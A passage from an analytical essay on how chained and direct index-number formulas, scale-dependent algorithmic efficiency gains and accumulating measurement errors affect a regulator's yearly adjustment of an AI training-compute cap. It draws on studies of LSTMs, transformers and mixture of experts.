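| Fisher | 2, 3 | 3.22× | 3.23× | 10.42× | 1.042 |

Laspeyres drifts because its gain is a harmonic mean, which leans towards each year's slower target. That was the second target in the first year and the first target in the second year. Paasche's gain is an arithmetic mean, which leans towards each year's faster target. If the runs had stayed at one per target throughout, all the Laspeyres and Paasche links would have used the same basket, and each index's links would have multiplied to exactly 10×.

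Fisher's exact result comes from its time-reversal property. Year 2 has the same runs as year 0 and the same ratio between the two requirements, so the second link undoes the first, apart from the tenfold fall in both requirements. The result is no longer exact if the mix of runs in year 2 differs from that in year 0. With two runs at the first target and three at the second in year 2, the direct gain is still 10×, but the chained Fisher gain is 10.42×.

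Drift compounds when the pattern repeats. If the two targets went through the same two-year cycle five times, each would need 100,000 times less compute after ten years. Chained Laspeyres would give about 30,000×, or 0.30 times the true gain, and chained Paasche about 334,000×, or 3.3 times the true gain. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP should then be 10^19 FLOP, but it would be 3.3 × 10^19 under chained Laspeyres and 3.0 × 10^18 under chained Paasche. Two regulators with identical measurements would therefore set caps that differ by a factor of 11 if they used different indices.

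### Divisia's continuous index

Shorter links might seem to be the answer, since requirements change less in a month than in a year. The French economist François Divisia took this idea to its limit in 1926 by treating prices and quantities as continuous functions of time. The total compute that developers use on the basket is V = Σ pq. In any instant, part of the change in V comes from changing requirements (Σ q dp) and part from changing runs (Σ p dq). Divisia divided the first part by V to get the instantaneous rate of price change, which is an average of the separate rates weighted by current shares. Adding up these rates over time gives the index. For an efficiency gain, the sign is reversed:

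ln E(0, T) = −∫ Σ s(t) · (d ln p(t)/dt) dt

The integral runs from year 0 to year T, and s(t) is a target's share of compute at time t.

A chained index depends on the path that requirements and compute shares take between the two dates. Suppose that two requirements fall from 100 to 10, one after the other, and that developers always put 80% of their compute into whichever target is improving. Each fall multiplies the gain by 10^0.8, for a total of 10^1.6, or about 40×. If developers instead always put 80% into the other target, the same two falls give a total of 10^0.4, or about 2.5×.

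Kurtzon (2017), in *How Much Does Formula vs. Chaining Matter for a Cost-of-Living Index?*, notes that the Divisia index equals a direct cost-of-living index only if consumers have homothetic preferences, the doubling assumption behind the superlative formulas. A household's spending shares then depend only on relative prices, and the index does not depend on the path prices take between the two dates. Developers who pursue whichever target is currently improving do not satisfy this assumption.

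As links become shorter, chained Laspeyres, Paasche and Törnqvist indices all approach the Divisia index, provided that prices move smoothly within each link. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a chained index is right. In the example above, all three would show a gain of about 40×. With yearly efficiency data, the links are too long for even this agreement. Kurtzon's argument that the formula matters little depends on prices changing very little in one month, whereas compute requirements may fall threefold from one link to the next. Diewert adds that nobody observes prices continuously, and that different approximations of the Divisia integral can differ considerably.

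### Prices that bounce

Most research on chain drift concerns prices that go down and come back up. The statistician Bohdan Szulc, who analysed the problem in 1983, called this bouncing. For example, suppose two goods each have half the weight in every link. In one period the first price doubles and the second halves, and in the next both return to their starting levels. The arithmetic mean of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so the index rises by 25% in each period. After two periods it is 56% higher, although both prices are back where they started. If the pattern repeats, after ten periods the index is more than nine times its starting level. Kurtzon observes that a chained index can rise faster than the price of any item in it.

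Drift can occur even when compute requirements never rise. In the two-target example, both requirements fell every year, but the ratio of the first to the second went from 1 to 0.4 and back to 1. When the requirements for all targets fall by the same proportion, the usual formulas give an index that falls by that proportion too, so only relative movement causes drift.

Fisher and Törnqvist cope well with a price bounce if the weights return together with the prices, but often they don't. The blog post *What is chain drift?* (2023) describes an example from Diewert in which the price goes back up as soon as a sale ends, but purchases take longer to recover. The chained indices do not return to their starting level, whereas the fixed-base ones do. The post suggests that a durable good might produce this pattern, since people who bought one in the sale do not need another.

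A trained model is durable too. Once a developer has a model that reaches a target, it has little reason to train another to the same standard, so training runs may surge when a target starts to take little compute and then decline. If so, each compute requirement would carry a large weight while it was falling quickly and a small weight afterwards. The chained gain would then be too high, which would make the cap too low, as in the 10.42× case. This is conjecture, because nobody publishes the number of training runs for each target.

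Even for groceries, chain drift can go in either direction. *Inflation measurement in the presence of stockpiling and smoothing of consumption* shows that stockpiling can push a chained price index down, while households that smooth their consumption push it up substantially.

### Drift in supermarket data

The size of the problem is clearest in shopping records. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) uses the purchases of about 30,000 British households a year from 2012 to 2019. The households scanned the barcodes of the food, drink, toiletries and cleaning products they brought home, recording more than 300 million transactions and about 300,000 distinct products in 178 categories. Fox and colleagues calculated monthly price indices from these records using several formulas.

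Prices fell by 16% over the eight years according to a Törnqvist index with monthly links. They rose by 2.5% according to a multilateral index, which compares every month with every other month and is transitive by construction. The direct Törnqvist comparison with January 2012 ended 19 percentage points above the chained index, close to the multilateral result. Fox and colleagues call the 16% fall implausibly large, and some categories look worse. The chained index fell by more than half in ten categories and rose by more than 20% in nine. The drift was upward in only 22 of the 178 categories. Quarterly links reduced the drift but still left the chained index well below the other two.

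Törnqvist is one of the formulas that should resist drift, so these results are a reason not to rely on the formula alone. But supermarket data are an extreme case. Households stock up during promotions and buy seasonal goods, and a monthly index over eight years has 95 links in which such behaviour can cause drift. A ten-year efficiency index with annual links would have ten. The US chained consumer price index also has monthly Törnqvist links, but it combines broad categories instead of barcodes, and *Chain drift in the chained consumer price index* (Cage, 2021) found only a little drift in it.

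The direct comparison also had a weakness, because by December 2019 only 32% of spending in the median category went to products that the households had also bought in January 2012. Its closeness to the multilateral index was partly luck. Fox and colleagues concede that the two indices need not agree in general, and in categories with high turnover the two indices sometimes differed substantially.

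### When chaining is safe

In his chapter for the manual *Consumer Price Index Theory*, Diewert passes on the standard advice, which comes from the economist Peter Hill. Hill recommends chaining when prices and quantities move in roughly one direction, but not when prices oscillate. For chaining, he recommends a formula such as Fisher's that treats the two years of each link symmetrically. Irving Fisher found in 1922 that his own index was close to transitive for 36 commodities over six years, and Diewert says that later researchers found the same for similar formulas.

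Alterman, Diewert and Feenstra identified a condition in 1999 under which Törnqvist links are exactly transitive. Each price must follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and each spending share must follow a straight line over time. The proof is short. Let b be the logarithm of a target's yearly multiplier, which is the same every year, and let its share s move by equal steps. The target's contribution to the chained index over T years is

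Σ ½(s_(t−1) + s_t) · b = T · b · ½(s_0 + s_T)

because the average of evenly spaced shares is the average of the first and the last. The right-hand side is the target's contribution to the direct comparison. The targets may improve at different rates. If one improves 4× a year and the other 2×, and the first target's share of compute rises steadily from 50% to 70% over ten years, both methods give 65,536×.

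The two methods give different results when a share jumps. Suppose the first target's share rises from 50% to 70% in the first year and stays there. The direct comparison still gives 65,536×, since it uses only the first and last shares. The chained index gives about 122,000×, which is more defensible here because the 50% share was out of date for nine of the ten years. Calling the whole difference "drift" can therefore be misleading.

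Kurtzon separates the drift caused by short-run movements that happen to be correlated with the weights from the effect of lasting changes in what people buy, which is worth keeping. The published version of the paper, *How much does formula versus chaining matter for a cost‐of‐living index?* (2022), calls the first part "spurious". To remove only that part, Kurtzon replaces each item's actual price changes with its average rate of change from the first month to the current one, and keeps updating the weights. In the two-target example, both requirements would then fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, each year. Any weighted average of two equal multipliers is the same multiplier, so every formula would give √10 × √10 = 10×.

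The method suits broad consumer categories that last for decades. It would be less useful for a compute cap because, like a direct comparison, it needs each target's requirement in both the first and last years. It therefore can't give an average rate of change since year 0 for a capability that was out of reach then.

### Do compute requirements trend smoothly?

In one respect, efficiency data look ideal for chaining. A compute requirement is the least compute that any known method needs, and developers can keep using an old method after a better one appears. A requirement therefore cannot rise unless they lose or conceal a method, whereas a price can rise when a sale ends or a harvest fails.

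Relative requirements can still bounce, because progress on different targets comes at different times. The compute requirement for Go, for instance, fell much faster than the one for image classification. If the slower targets later catch up, the ratio of requirements moves away from its starting value and then returns, as in the two-target example. Nobody can yet check how often this happens, because even the data on image classifiers are too sparse for yearly estimates.

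The weights are less likely to meet the straight-line condition. Targets such as FrontierMath Tier 4 can go from out of reach to outdated in little more than a year, and weights that appear and vanish this quickly do not change in equal steps.

Measurement error also acts like a bounce. Suppose the requirements of two targets each fall threefold every year, so the true gain over two years is 9×, but researchers overestimate the first target's requirement in year 1 by a factor of two. They then measure multipliers of 1.5 and 3 in the first year, and 6 and 3 in the second. With equal weights in every link, chaining harmonic means gives 2 × 4 = 8×, and chaining arithmetic means gives 2.25 × 4.5 = 10.1×. A direct comparison of years 0 and 2 gives the correct 9× because it doesn't use the year 1 estimate. If the same error occurred every second year for ten years, chained harmonic means would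 leave the cap 80% too high, and chained arithmetic means would leave it about 45% too low.

A factor-of-two error is plausible, given the roughly fivefold gap in training compute between Grok 4 and GPT-5. A regulator that measured only the less efficient of two such models one year would record slow progress that year and very fast progress the next.

Geometric means with constant weights give exactly 9× in this example if the target stays in the basket, because the factor of two enters one link as a loss and the next as a gain. If the regulator instead retires the first target after year 1 and replaces it with another whose requirement also falls threefold, the first link remains at 2.12×, the second is 3×, and the product is 6.4×. Turnover of targets, the main reason to chain, can therefore make a temporary error permanent by removing the target before the offsetting gain is recorded.

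### The case against chaining, and the replies

A direct comparison by any of the usual formulas lies between the smallest and largest of the separate gains, but a chained index can fall outside that range, as it did in giving 7.86× for two targets that each gained 10×. *Chain Index* (Abe, 2025) also lists identity among the properties that chaining can lose, since a chained index may not return to 1 when every requirement is back at its old level. Critics conclude that a statistician who finds drift with Walsh's test should return to a fixed base.

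Diewert replies that this rule would always select the fixed base, however bad it was, because a direct comparison of two identical periods automatically gives 1 and so cannot fail Walsh's test. Meanwhile, the fixed-base index would run out of matching products. Diewert would use the test to judge formulas, but not to choose between chained and direct indices. The 2004 international consumer price manual, quoted by Fox and colleagues, also favors chaining when products disappear rapidly.

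A fixed-base index can also change between two years with identical requirements. Diewert credits Hill with pointing out this identity problem. Suppose that no requirement changes between years 1 and 2 of the two-target example, but developers move from three runs at the first target and one at the second to one at the first and three at the second. The direct Fisher gain since year 0 drops from 3.22× to 2.59×, and the cap rises by 24% even though no algorithm got better or worse. The chained index does not change, because the link between two years with identical requirements is 1. This is a substantial advantage for a regulator who has to announce a new cap every year.

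Another critic, Peter von der Lippe, objects that chaining makes no sense between countries, which have no natural order. This objection does not apply to a compute cap, because years do have a natural order. In 1993, Diewert found no clear winner but said he would choose the chain system with Fisher's formula if he had to.

In his later chapter, Diewert prefers to link each period to the earlier one whose prices and quantities it most resembles, whether or not the two are adjacent. Year 2 of the two-target example has the same ratio of requirements as year 0, so this rule would link those two years directly and give 10×. In the supermarket data, the rule reduced the median gap with the multilateral index only from 0.13 to 0.09 percentage points a month, because the most similar month was often the one just before. An efficiency index would be more constrained, since it can only link years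 that have targets in common. If targets last about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, there will rarely be more than one or two earlier years to choose from.

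## Efficiency gains that depend on the scale of training

Each link in a chained index compares two generations of algorithms, and the examples so far have used a single efficiency multiplier per link for every target. With real algorithms, the multiplier can depend on the size of the training run. A new method might halve the compute needed for a weak model but cut the compute for a strong one a hundredfold. A regulator therefore has to choose the scale at which to measure each link. If the scales are wrong, the index can be wrong by orders of magnitude even when every measurement is accurate.

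### The multiplier as a function of compute

The multiplier f(C) is defined so that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with compute C. The gain is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C.

The scaling law L(C) = m + a · C^(−b) shows how this can happen. Suppose both algorithms have the same floor m, and the new one matches the old one's loss with compute C′. Then

a_new · C′^(−b_new) = a_old · C^(−b_old)

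Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives

f(C) = (a_old / a_new)^(1/b_new) · C^(1 − b_old/b_new)

If the two exponents are equal, the multiplier does not depend on C. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, its advantage grows without limit as runs get larger. At a small enough scale, f(C) is below 1 and the new algorithm is worse than the old one.

A gain can also depend on scale even when the network's architecture stays the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" rule, which uses more data in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues used the published scaling laws to derive f(C) for this switch. Their formula gives a gain of about 1× at 10^19 FLOP, 7× at 10^23 and 18× at 10^24. The switch therefore offers a large gain under a 10^24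 FLOP cap but almost none under a 10^19 FLOP cap.

### Why frontier links do not multiply

Let R_k(T) be the compute that generation k of the algorithm needs to reach performance T. If every link uses the same T, the product of the links equals the direct comparison, because the intermediate requirements cancel. This holds no matter how strongly the gains depend on scale.

Researchers more often measure a new method on the largest models of its time, whose performance rises every year. If the first link uses performance T_1 and the second uses T_2, the product is

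R_0(T_1)/R_1(T_1) × R_1(T_2)/R_2(T_2)

The middle terms no longer cancel, because R_1(T_1) and R_1(T_2) are what the first generation needs to reach two different levels of performance, the second higher than the first. A better index formula does not help, because Laspeyres, Fisher and Törnqvist are different ways of weighting several targets, and each of these links has only one.

### Five generations and three answers

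An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each of five successive generations has f(C) = 2 · C^0.1 relative to the one before, where C is measured in units of the largest base-year run. The largest run grows 4× per generation, from 1 unit in the base year to 1,024 in the fifth generation.

A statistician who measures each link at that year's largest scale puts those five numbers into f(C). The product is

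2^5 × (4 × 16 × 64 × 256 × 1,024)^0.1 = 32 × (4^15)^0.1 = 32 × 8 = 256

The base-year algorithm used 1 unit of compute to reach base-year performance. The first new generation reaches the same performance with 1/f(1) = 0.5 units. At 0.5 units, the multiplier is 2 × 0.5^0.1 = 1.87, so the second generation needs 0.5/1.87 = 0.27 units. After five generations, the requirement is 0.0585 units, a gain of 1/0.0585, or 17×.

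To hold final performance fixed, the calculation starts with the fifth generation's run of 1,024 units and works backwards. The fourth generation would need C units, where C/f(C) = 1,024. That means C^0.9 = 2,048, so C is about 4,780. Four more such steps show that the base-year algorithm would need about 15.3 million units, a gain of about 15,000× over the five generations.

| Generation | Link at the year's largest scale | Link at base-year performance | Link at final performance |
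|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30× | 2.00× | 10.5× |
| 2 | 2.64× | 1.87× | 8.3× |
| 3 | 3.03× | 1.75× | 6.7× |
| 4 | 3.48× | 1.66× | 5.5× |
| 5 | 4.00× | 1.58× | 4.7× |
| Product | 256× | 17× | about 15,000× |

The cap should use the 17× figure, because the rule K_t = K_0/E_t is meant to keep the best lawful model as capable as it was in the base year, and the compute needed for that model fell by a factor of 17. If the regulator divided by 256 instead, the cap would be 15 times too low, and the best lawful model would only match what the base-year algorithm could do with about 1% of the original cap. Dividing by 15,000 would make the cap almost 900 times too low.

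The other two figures measure different things. The 15,000× figure measures how much more compute it would have taken to build today's best model with the old algorithm. The 256× figure is correct only for a target that nobody chose, one that would have taken the base-year algorithm about 740 units.

In index-number terms, base-year performance is a one-item Laspeyres basket, and final performance is a one-item Paasche basket. The Fisher gain would be the geometric mean of the gains measured with these two baskets, about 506×, which is even further from 17× than the chained figure is. Unlike Fisher's formula, a rule that preserves the base year's limit does not treat the two years symmetrically.

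Chaining can still give the right answer if the regulator measures each link at the previous year's cap:

K_t = K_(t−1) / f_t(K_(t−1))

Here f_t is the multiplier function for year t. In practice, researchers would train last year's best algorithm with all the compute that last year's cap allowed, then find the smallest run in which this year's algorithm matches its performance. Neither run would exceed last year's cap, whereas training the base-year algorithm to today's performance would.

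Most published estimates come from a different setting, where the largest training runs grow every year. Today's largest runs use about a hundred times the draft treaty's compute limit. With the example's exponent of 0.1, a link measured at 10^26 FLOP would be 58% larger than the same link measured at 10^24 FLOP.

### The switch from LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence that efficiency gains in language modelling depend on scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar sizes, on the same web text. For each architecture, they tested eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs and used the results to set the rate for the full runs. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

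The fitted exponent b was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The exponents of the two transformers are close, so the improvements between them give a gain that changes little over the range tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Putting the published constants into the formula for f(C) gives

f(C) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

for the switch from the LSTM to the modern transformer. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain:

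| LSTM training compute | Implied gain from the modern transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 26× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 93× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 340× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,200× |

These figures are approximate because they rely on rounded constants. At a loss of 5.3, for example, the rounded constants give 6.8×, whereas Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9×. Only the first two rows are near the experimental range, and the others are extrapolations.

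The table also shows that a regulator can err in the opposite direction from the 256× example. Suppose the cap was 10^24 FLOP when everyone used LSTMs, and the regulator tested the transformer in runs of only about 10^16 FLOP. The regulator would divide the cap by 7 instead of 1,200 and leave it about 170 times too high.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using different methods. In published results on English-to-French translation, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18. From this and a second comparison, the researchers estimated the transformer's efficiency gain at 20× to 50×. They also trained small language models at two sizes. Methods they expected to help only in large runs made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger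 ones. A regulator who tested such a method only in small runs would conclude that it did not threaten the cap.

### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues next asked how much of the 22,000-fold gain in language models they could explain. They combined the gains from the switch to transformers, the Chinchilla rule, several smaller improvements, and a factor of two for "mixture of experts", a design in which each input passes through only part of the network. Because the gains depend on scale, they had to assign a scale to each year, which they did using an estimate that the compute in leading models grew 4.2× a year.

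The current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives 3,360× for 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1× a year. That leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, some of which may come from better data. Some figures from earlier versions are still in circulation. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives 6,930×. *Linkpost*, a summary from MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, gives an older estimate that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 91% of the gains at the scale of 2025's leading models.

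The 3,360× figure corresponds to the 15,000× in the invented example because it compares LSTMs with later methods at the performance of 2023's leading models. At the performance of a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, the measured gain over the LSTM is only 7.9×. Both figures could be correct, but neither is the right divisor for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The 22,000-fold estimate has the same limitation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), its source, cautions that the extrapolation neglects scale dependence. The paper dates the gain to 2014–2023, which gives 3.04× a year, whereas Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012, which gives 2.48×. Compounded over ten years, the two rates differ by a factor of about 7.5.

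### Growth without any new algorithm

When a gain depends on scale, measured efficiency can rise for years after the last real improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, gives an example. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018's models and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025's. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make their training runs larger. Efficiency measured against the LSTM still rises tenfold from 2018 to 2025, or 39% a year, although the algorithm has not changed.

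Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their projections. They considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, identical except that each used more compute than the last. The efficiency multiplier grew by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stayed at 2× relative to dense transformers, which use the whole network for every input.

For a cap, the correct growth rate in this case is zero. Once the regulator has lowered the cap to account for transformers and mixture of experts, a developer who repeats the same recipe gains nothing further. A chained index shows zero growth because the link between two years with the same algorithm is 1 at any scale. A direct comparison with LSTMs would also show zero growth at a fixed base-year level of performance. The spurious 63% appears only when the regulator keeps an old reference algorithm but raises the level of performance every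 year.

The blog post also roughly estimates progress at a fixed level of performance. Nanochat, a small language model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and cost about 600 times less to train seven years later. The post suggests the reduction could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning algorithms, 2.5× better fitting of the software to the hardware and 8× better data. A cap counts operations, not dollars, so cheaper hardware is irrelevant to it, and most of the software tuning probably is too. That leaves 40× from algorithms and data, or about 1.7× a year, close to what Hernandez and Brown measured when they held AlexNet's accuracy fixed. But the breakdown is a guess by someone who claims no expertise in training language models, and GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards.

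### How quickly a fixed cap loses force

If much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, the historical rate may be a poor guide to progress under a cap, as Tillman argued for Forethought in August 2026. The draft treaty supports its ban on algorithmic research with a rate of 3× a year, which partly reflects growth in training runs that a cap would stop. A hard cap would then lose effectiveness more slowly than the treaty implies, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

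Tillman shows the size of the effect with figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency grew 21,400-fold (about 3.5× a year) if the scale of training grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold (about 1.9× a year) if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. Over ten years, the slower rate compounds to roughly 550×, compared with 59,049× at 3× a year.

The 155-fold figure does not apply at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is a million times higher than 10^18. According to the fitted curves, the efficiency gained by switching from LSTMs to transformers is almost 50 times as large at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^18. A cap of 10^24 FLOP in place since 2017 would therefore probably have weakened more than Tillman's calculation implies. Tillman does say that the rate applies only to the chosen level of compute.

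The argument is stronger for a cap that starts now. Developers already use transformers, so the switch to them is part of the base-year algorithm and cannot lower compute requirements again. Tillman notes that this switch accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain, and that progress at constant compute looks far slower without it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. At that rate, a cap would fall to about a fourteenth of its starting level in ten years. The rate excludes gains from better data, which is the largest single factor in the post's account of nanochat.

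Sanderson and colleagues are less optimistic about limits on computation. In their small-scale experiments, methods that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×, and they conclude that restricting hardware cannot prevent all algorithmic progress. Their conclusion is compatible with Tillman's claim, which is about the speed of progress. A gain of 3.5× is modest for several years of research, and one of the methods they class as useful at every scale, FlashAttention, may not count because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

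Future methods could also depart from this pattern. Tillman compares algorithms to items in a series of pools, each of which opens only when training runs reach a certain size. On this view, past progress at constant compute is weak evidence of how much remains to be found in the pool that a given cap leaves open, so progress under a cap could be faster or slower than before.

### Mixture of experts and the *AI 2040* plan

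Tillman also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much gains depend on scale, because they treat mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain. He cites estimates of 7× at 10^22 FLOP from one paper and 20× at 10^20 FLOP from another. The estimates differ, but both papers find that the gain grows with compute. Sanderson and colleagues also estimate a gain of about 7× and expect the greatest benefits above 10^23 FLOP.

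Gundlach and colleagues based their 2× on comparisons that hold the number of experts constant. In the current version of their paper, they accept that newer ways of adding experts may depend on scale, but say these fall outside the period they studied. If Tillman is right, the multiplier would rise with every larger run even against dense transformers, contrary to the finding of no growth, and the 2× link would be too small at the scale of a 10^24 cap.

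The same reasoning applies to plans that restrict algorithms and let compute grow. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends but does not predict a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By Tillman's reading, training runs in the plan grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, while governments slow algorithmic progress.

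Tillman doubts that governments could hold algorithms back under those conditions. A scale-dependent method has a greater advantage in larger runs, which makes it easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers could hardly miss it. A method with an efficiency multiplier of 3× at 10^26 FLOP would reach 12× at 10^32 FLOP if the multiplier grew with compute as C^0.1, and about 140× if it grew as C^0.28.

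*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the scenario, describes a related danger. Companies in the plan may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, a government could quickly adopt the forbidden methods with far more compute than existed when researchers tested them. Any estimate of their gains based on the original tests would be too low.

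One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement also overstates the experimental evidence, largely dismissing the possibility that a small laboratory could find a way to build superintelligence without massive compute because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' similar figure is a share of past gains at the scale of the leading models, nearly all of it from two changes, not the probability that the next important method will need a large run. Another commenter, who worked on the scenario, would rather restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. That proposal is closer to a compute cap, and it depends on the same unknown rate of progress at constant scale.

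### Tiny experiments and missing methods

Gundlach and colleagues did their final runs in three days on eight older Nvidia V100 chips. The curves fit these small runs closely, but a good fit at 10^17 FLOP is weak evidence that the curves hold at 10^24. A 25% change in the gap between the two exponents can move the 3,360× total to anywhere from about 500× to 36,000×, even if the curves still agree at 10^16.

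Gundlach and colleagues may also have trained their LSTMs poorly. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, improved the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers or change how it grows with compute. Earlier results are mixed. Studies they cite from 2017 and 2022 found that network design had little effect on how loss improves with more data, while a 2021 study of speech models found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

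Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason through problems, is a larger omission. Gundlach and colleagues measure only text prediction, and cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much compute in the earlier training. Tillman expects this kind of gain to depend strongly on scale, since a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reward it for success, and small models tend to stop improving sooner. But he finds no conclusive evidence, and nobody has published an f(C) for post-training, which a regulator would need in order to hold capability constant.

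Some methods may even help less as runs grow. According to a paper Tillman cites, data filtering (removing poor text before training) helps small runs, but with enough compute it is best to use all the data. Under a falling cap, gains of this kind would increase every year. Suppose the five generations in the invented example each had f(C) = 2 · C^(−0.1) instead. The links at each year's largest scale would then multiply to only 4×, while the gain at base-year performance would be 69×. A regulator who relied on results from the largest runs would leave the cap 17 times too high.

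## How errors in yearly estimates accumulate over a decade

A regulator who measures each link at the right scale will still measure it with some error. A chained index multiplies its links, so it multiplies their errors too, and taking logarithms turns both products into sums. Let u_t be the error in the logarithm of the estimated gain for year t. If Ê is the measured index, then after n years

ln Ê(0, n) = Σ ln E(t − 1, t) + Σ u_t

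Chain drift aside, the first sum is the true gain and the second is the measurement error. If the errors add up to 0.1, the cap is about 10% too low, and if they add up to 0.69, it is half what it should be. The total error after ten years depends on how large the yearly errors are and how they relate to each other. The error figures below are illustrative because nobody has yet run such an index.

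### Random errors and constant bias

Suppose the yearly errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of σ. Their variances add, so the sum of n errors has a standard deviation of σ√n. With σ = 0.2, a single link has a 95% chance of being right to within a factor of about 1.5. After ten links, the standard deviation is 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, and the 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.63 = 1.24 in each direction, which is a factor of 3.5. If efficiency truly tripled every year and the cap started at 10^24 FLOP, the year-ten cap should be 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, but the 95% range runs from 4.9 × 10^18 to 5.8 × 10^19.

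A constant bias accumulates faster than random errors because it never averages out. If every link is 10% too high, the index after ten years is 1.1^10 = 2.6 times its true value. In any one year, this bias is half the size of a typical random error, so it would be hard to notice. From the fifth year on, it contributes more to the total error than the random errors typically do. Even someone who knew the true gains would need about seventeen years of links to distinguish this bias from random error at the usual 95% confidence level.

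Real errors probably lie between these cases, since one institute would use much the same method every year. If a quarter of the variance in each link comes from a cause that affects all the links alike, the ten-year range widens from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 9, even though each link is as accurate as before.

A law that lowered the cap on a fixed schedule would be more exposed, because any error in the assumed rate would apply in full every year. If the schedule assumed 3× a year and the true rate was 2.5×, the cap would be about six times too low after ten years.

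### Errors that cancel

A link compares two compute requirements, and each requirement normally belongs to two links. Let r_t be the logarithm of the requirement in year t and v_t the error in measuring it. The estimated link is

(r_(t−1) + v_(t−1)) − (r_t + v_t)

so u_t = v_(t−1) − v_t. When the links are added up, every error between the first and last years appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only v_0 − v_n remains, so the error after ten years is no larger than the error in a single link.

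This works only if both links use the same measurement. If researchers measure a model once as the new model in one link and again as the old model in the next, the two errors may differ. In the table below, each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives each link a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Measurements of each intermediate model | Standard deviation after ten links | 95% range |
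|---|---|---|
| One, used in both links | 0.20 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 0.47 | Factor of 2.5 |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 0.63 | Factor of 3.5 |

The middle row may be the most realistic, because an estimate of a model's training compute, even a guess at an undisclosed figure, can carry over from one link to the next, but the model's score on a retired benchmark can't.

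Retesting can also bias the index. A regulator who looks for the lowest compute requirement will tend to choose a recipe whose measurement came out too low. Suppose researchers test two equally good recipes each year, with the errors assumed in the table, and keep the lower result. That result will be about 8% too low on average. If the next link starts from the same result, the bias cancels. But if researchers first retest the old recipe, they remove the bias from its result and not from the new recipe's, so every link overstates the gain by about 8%. After ten years, the index is 2.2 times too high. The regulator can avoid this by also retesting the new recipe before using it in a link.

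### What a direct comparison needs

A direct comparison involves only two measurements, so its error does not have to grow with the number of years. If the target is base-year performance, the regulator needs a reliable record of what the base-year model could do and how much compute it took. For any other target, someone has to get the base-year recipe working again.

Even a direct comparison with no intermediate links can go wrong, as the one between nanochat and GPT-2 shows. Willison (2026) quotes nanochat's creator, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the cost of training at about $43,000 for GPT-2 and $73 for nanochat. That works out to a fall of 2.5× a year.

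But these figures are costs rather than FLOP. In the blog post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, Hans Gundlach tries to separate the causes of the reduction and has to guess how many passes over the data were used to train GPT-2. He warns that the prices and the number of passes could easily be off by a factor of four. This error does not compound, so over ten years a factor of four amounts to 15% a year. A regulator could avoid most of it by requiring developers to record their training compute in the base year.

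Retraining an old recipe introduces a different problem, because there may be nobody who still knows how to tune it. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD, an older method of adjusting a model's parameters, when it processed more than 128 examples at a time. A 2025 study they cite found only a very small difference between SGD with the right settings and the newer Adam method, though researchers had long thought SGD inherently worse for transformers. A badly tuned old recipe appears to need more compute than it does, which makes the measured gain too large and the cap too low. The error tends to go in this direction because better tuning can only reduce the compute required. A chained index has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since researchers are more likely to know how to tune last year's recipe than one from ten years ago.

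### Gains measured one change at a time

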